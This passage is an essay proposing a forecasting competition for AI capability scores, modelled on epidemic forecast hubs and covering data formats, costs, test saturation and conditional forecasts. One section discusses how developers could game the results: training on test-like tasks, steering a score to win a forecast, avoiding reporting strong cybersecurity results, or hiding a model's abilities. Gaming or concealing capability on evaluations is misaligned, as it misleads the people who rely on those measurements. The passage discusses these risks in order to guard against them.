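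The organiser can now say that version 2.1 of model M solved 62% of new tasks of this kind with the named software and budget, that its success rate on similar tasks is probably between 55% and 69%, and that it does better than its predecessor under the same conditions. The result does not show that the model can do 62% of a software engineer's job, or that it could not solve the 76 failed tasks with better tools. All the forecasters' 95% intervals contained the result, but one result is not enough to show that they are well calibrated.

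### Using the hubs' software

An organiser could build the forecasting side on the hubverse, a free collection of software and data standards for running hubs. FluSight has adopted it. The hubverse's developers say infectious disease was the original motivation, but they intend the tools to work for other kinds of forecast.

Each hub's configuration files list the permitted targets, dates and probability levels. The middle column below shows one row of a submission from an influenza example by Kim and colleagues, and the last column shows an invented equivalent for the round above.

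| Field | Influenza forecast | AI capability forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | FluSight baseline | Evaluator A |
| Reference date | 17 December 2022 | 15 March 2027 |
| Target | New influenza hospital admissions in a week | Percentage of new tasks solved |
| Horizon | 1 week | 1 round |
| Location | 25 (the code for Massachusetts) | Model M 2.1, named software, 2 million tokens |
| End date | 24 December 2022 | 30 April 2027 |
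| Quantile level | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Value | 496 | 54 |

The only field that needs a new meaning is the location, which becomes the AI model and the test conditions.

When an entrant submits a file through GitHub, hubValidations checks it against the hub's rules. *Testing framework for hubverse hub validations*, by Krystalli, Ray and Gruson, describes the program as a simple interface for checking forecasts and the information about their makers. hubEnsembles then combines the accepted forecasts, and hubEvals scores them. Disease forecasters outside the largest agencies also use these tools. California's health department used them to launch a West Nile virus challenge, and a member of its staff told hubverse that the standard format and checks encouraged outside teams to take part. But running a hub is still the most technical job in the system, according to *The Hubverse*.

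The hubverse handles forecasts, but the organiser also needs a format for the AI test results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest equivalent, a shared format and public archive that held results for more than 22,000 models by May 2026. Each record can include the model's settings, the uncertainty of the score and whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. Software checks new records before they enter the archive, and nobody can overwrite an accepted record, so corrections stay visible.

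The archive deliberately keeps conflicting results. LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, because evaluators used different testing software. Batzner and colleagues store both scores and record the difference in method. The format accepts incomplete records, which makes it easier to gather old results, but a competition should require every field used in its target.

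### What a round costs and who pays

Running the models may be the cheapest part of the competition. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists the cost of testing Claude Opus 5 as $1.29 per task. At that rate, one run of 200 tasks would cost $258, and running two models three times each would cost about $1,550. Costs vary greatly between models, though. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* lists runs costing $4.16 and $585.71 for two models that both scored zero.

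New tasks would probably cost far more. If an expert charged $100 an hour and took five hours to write and check each task, 200 tasks would cost $100,000. Collecting problems that people have already reported, as the K Prize does, is cheaper but limits the competition to subjects in which people regularly report new problems publicly.

Hosting needn't cost much. *Competition platforms* (Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, 2024) found that 317 of 367 AI contests in 2023 used an outside platform. Some of these platforms are free, including Codabench, which also supplies basic computing power. Prizes are optional but can be large. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers $175,000 a year across its bot tournaments.

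Public agencies and grants have supported much of the hubs' work, and some teams had their own funding. Short grants are a risk for any such project. According to *A full software stack for epidemic disease management* (2026), many epidemic forecasting tools have disappeared or gone unmaintained after their project funding ended. A capability competition would be especially vulnerable because it needs years of results before its coverage estimates are reliable. Developers could pay a standard fee into a common fund, but they shouldn't be able to choose the tasks or withhold a result. Government funding would avoid some of the conflict of interest, but it would expose the competition to changes in policy.

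### When entrants can change the outcome

Unlike a hub team, a developer can change the outcome it forecasts. It can train its model on the type of task in the test, which raises the score without necessarily making the model better at anything else. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that some people's job is to improve scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that Anthropic often puts first in its announcements.

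A developer may also prefer a low score. Many respondents to the 2025 survey thought AI companies would avoid reporting strong results on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, because high scores would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the respondents' forecasts were too low. The incentive may still exist, even though high scores appeared that year.

A forecasting competition gives developers another reason to interfere with their models' scores. A developer that can hold its model's score at 60% could predict a narrow range around 60% and receive an excellent WIS. The organiser should therefore bar developers from winning prizes for forecasts of their own models, and fix the model version before announcing the details of the test. Outside evaluators should also be allowed to use their own tools and, if the developer agrees, to train the model further on similar tasks. If the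 score then rises sharply, the original setup understated what the model can do.

These measures make manipulation harder but can't rule it out. Organisers have no general way to distinguish training for a test from training for the skill it is meant to measure. A low score also doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since the developer may have hidden it or the evaluators may not have found a method that elicits it.

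### Few releases and related results

The US COVID-19 hub's evaluators could use 79 weeks of death forecasts. A capability competition with four rounds a year would take about five years to reach 20 rounds, and a single model release during that time can make a long-range forecast obsolete. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed.

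Adding benchmarks to each round helps less than it seems to. Zeng and Papailiopoulos studied public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks the models shared. Ten benchmarks whose forecast errors had a correlation of 0.8 would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent benchmarks.

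Relying on one source causes a similar problem. Costa collected 71 quantitative results about AI progress and found that 73% came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those results share tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect all of them.

The best available remedy is to test several developers' models in every round, include smaller models and routine updates, and report coverage by round as well as by forecast. Independent organisers could also run parallel tests of the same skill with their own tasks. Jumps in capability matter most, but they are rare, so any schedule will include few of them and the competition will remain weakest at predicting them.

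### Tests that wear out

Unlike counts of hospital admissions, benchmark scores have a maximum, and they often come close to it. By 1 September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's version of SWE-bench Verified had scored between 96.2% and 97%. The gap between first and third place was four tasks out of 500, too small to show which model was better. Vals AI has since archived the test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro, until the company has new, uncontaminated tests.

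Writing new tasks each round lets the organiser raise the difficulty before scores get too high, but changing the difficulty breaks the comparison with earlier rounds. Some forecasting questions include rules for test changes in advance. For example, the Manifold prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* will use any updated test collection that is a clear successor of comparable difficulty.

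Even a modest revision can change the answer to such a question. Costa compared seven models' time horizons on two versions of METR's tests and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A revision of that size would shorten a measured doubling time of 4.1 months to 3.4 months, which is two answer brackets lower in the Manifold market. The factor of 2.3 is uncertain because it rests on only seven models. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in scale would take 23 to 31 models tested on both versions.

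Organisers should therefore run a fixed group of older models, ranging from weak to strong, on every new set of tasks, although keeping these models available for years is difficult when developers retire them. Organisers should also state when a revision cancels a question. The 2025 survey had to cancel one about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, because the company removed the category.

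### A score is not a capability

A benchmark score only stands in for a broader ability, whereas a death count measures what health officials care about, apart from reporting errors. In the 2025 survey, the best result on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems, was 1.13 on a scale where 1 represents human experts, but the model had attempted only five of the problems. Epoch AI adds that the problems are unusually tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research, so the score doesn't mean that AI can automate that research.

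Forecasters who are good at predicting benchmark scores may still be poor at predicting what AI will do in the world. A competition can reduce this problem by including some outcomes that people care about directly, such as whether a model's code changes pass review at a real company. These outcomes take longer to collect and depend on customers and prices as well as on the model. How well benchmark scores predict them is still an open question for most kinds of work.

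### Stating capability under given conditions

Part of the gap between a model's score and its capability comes from elicitation. Epidemic modellers faced a comparable problem when projecting months ahead, because outcomes depended on decisions and variants that nobody could predict. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, therefore asked for conditional projections, which describe the path hospital admissions would follow if specified events occurred.

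In nearly every round, modelling teams made projections for four scenarios, which combined two versions of one assumption with two versions of another. In July 2022, for example, one assumption was about booster uptake and the other was about a new variant. *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 14 (July 19, 2022)* (COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, 2022) calls this variant "purely hypothetical". The projections in each public round covered 12 to 52 weeks.

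A conditional projection can fail because its assumptions didn't come true or because the model mispredicted what would follow from them. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023) separates these two causes. Unexpected variants invalidated the assumptions in seven of the 14 public rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. The evaluation excluded those weeks and scored only the scenarios closest to what had happened, which left 31% of the total. Within that 31%, the ensemble's 95% intervals for cases contained 79% of outcomes, compared with about 40% for a typical individual model. The teams were therefore overconfident even when their assumptions were roughly right.

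AI forecasters have already made conditional forecasts of this kind. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent program and 87% with the best public programs. One Claude model had scored about 33% with their simple program and 62.2% with the best alternative.

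The best result at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, a little below the higher forecast. The forecasts for Cybench were 55% and 66%, and the best result was 82%. Only the higher forecasts are comparable with these results, because the lower ones assume the researchers' own software, which is limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The condition for the higher forecasts is also loosely defined, because "the best public program" changes over time and differs between models.

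A competition could define both conditions exactly and test them. The table extends the invented round to two kinds of software and two budgets.

| | 2 million tokens per task | 20 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent program | 62% | 67% |
| Best program available on 15 March | 71% | 80% |

Forecasters would submit separate quantiles for each of the four cells. An epidemic follows only one path, so the Scenario Modeling Hub could never check most of its projections against a matching outcome. The organiser of an AI competition can run the model under all four conditions and score every forecast. If a condition can't be run as planned, perhaps because a developer refuses the larger budget, the organiser would cancel that cell and not count it as a forecasting error.

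The organiser can then report that the model solves 62% of the tasks with basic software and a small budget, and 80% with the best software of the day and ten times the budget. A better agent program could raise the score above 80% the following month. Metaculus (2026) estimates that good supporting software improves a forecasting bot by as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The organiser should therefore date the claim and retest the same model when much better software arrives.
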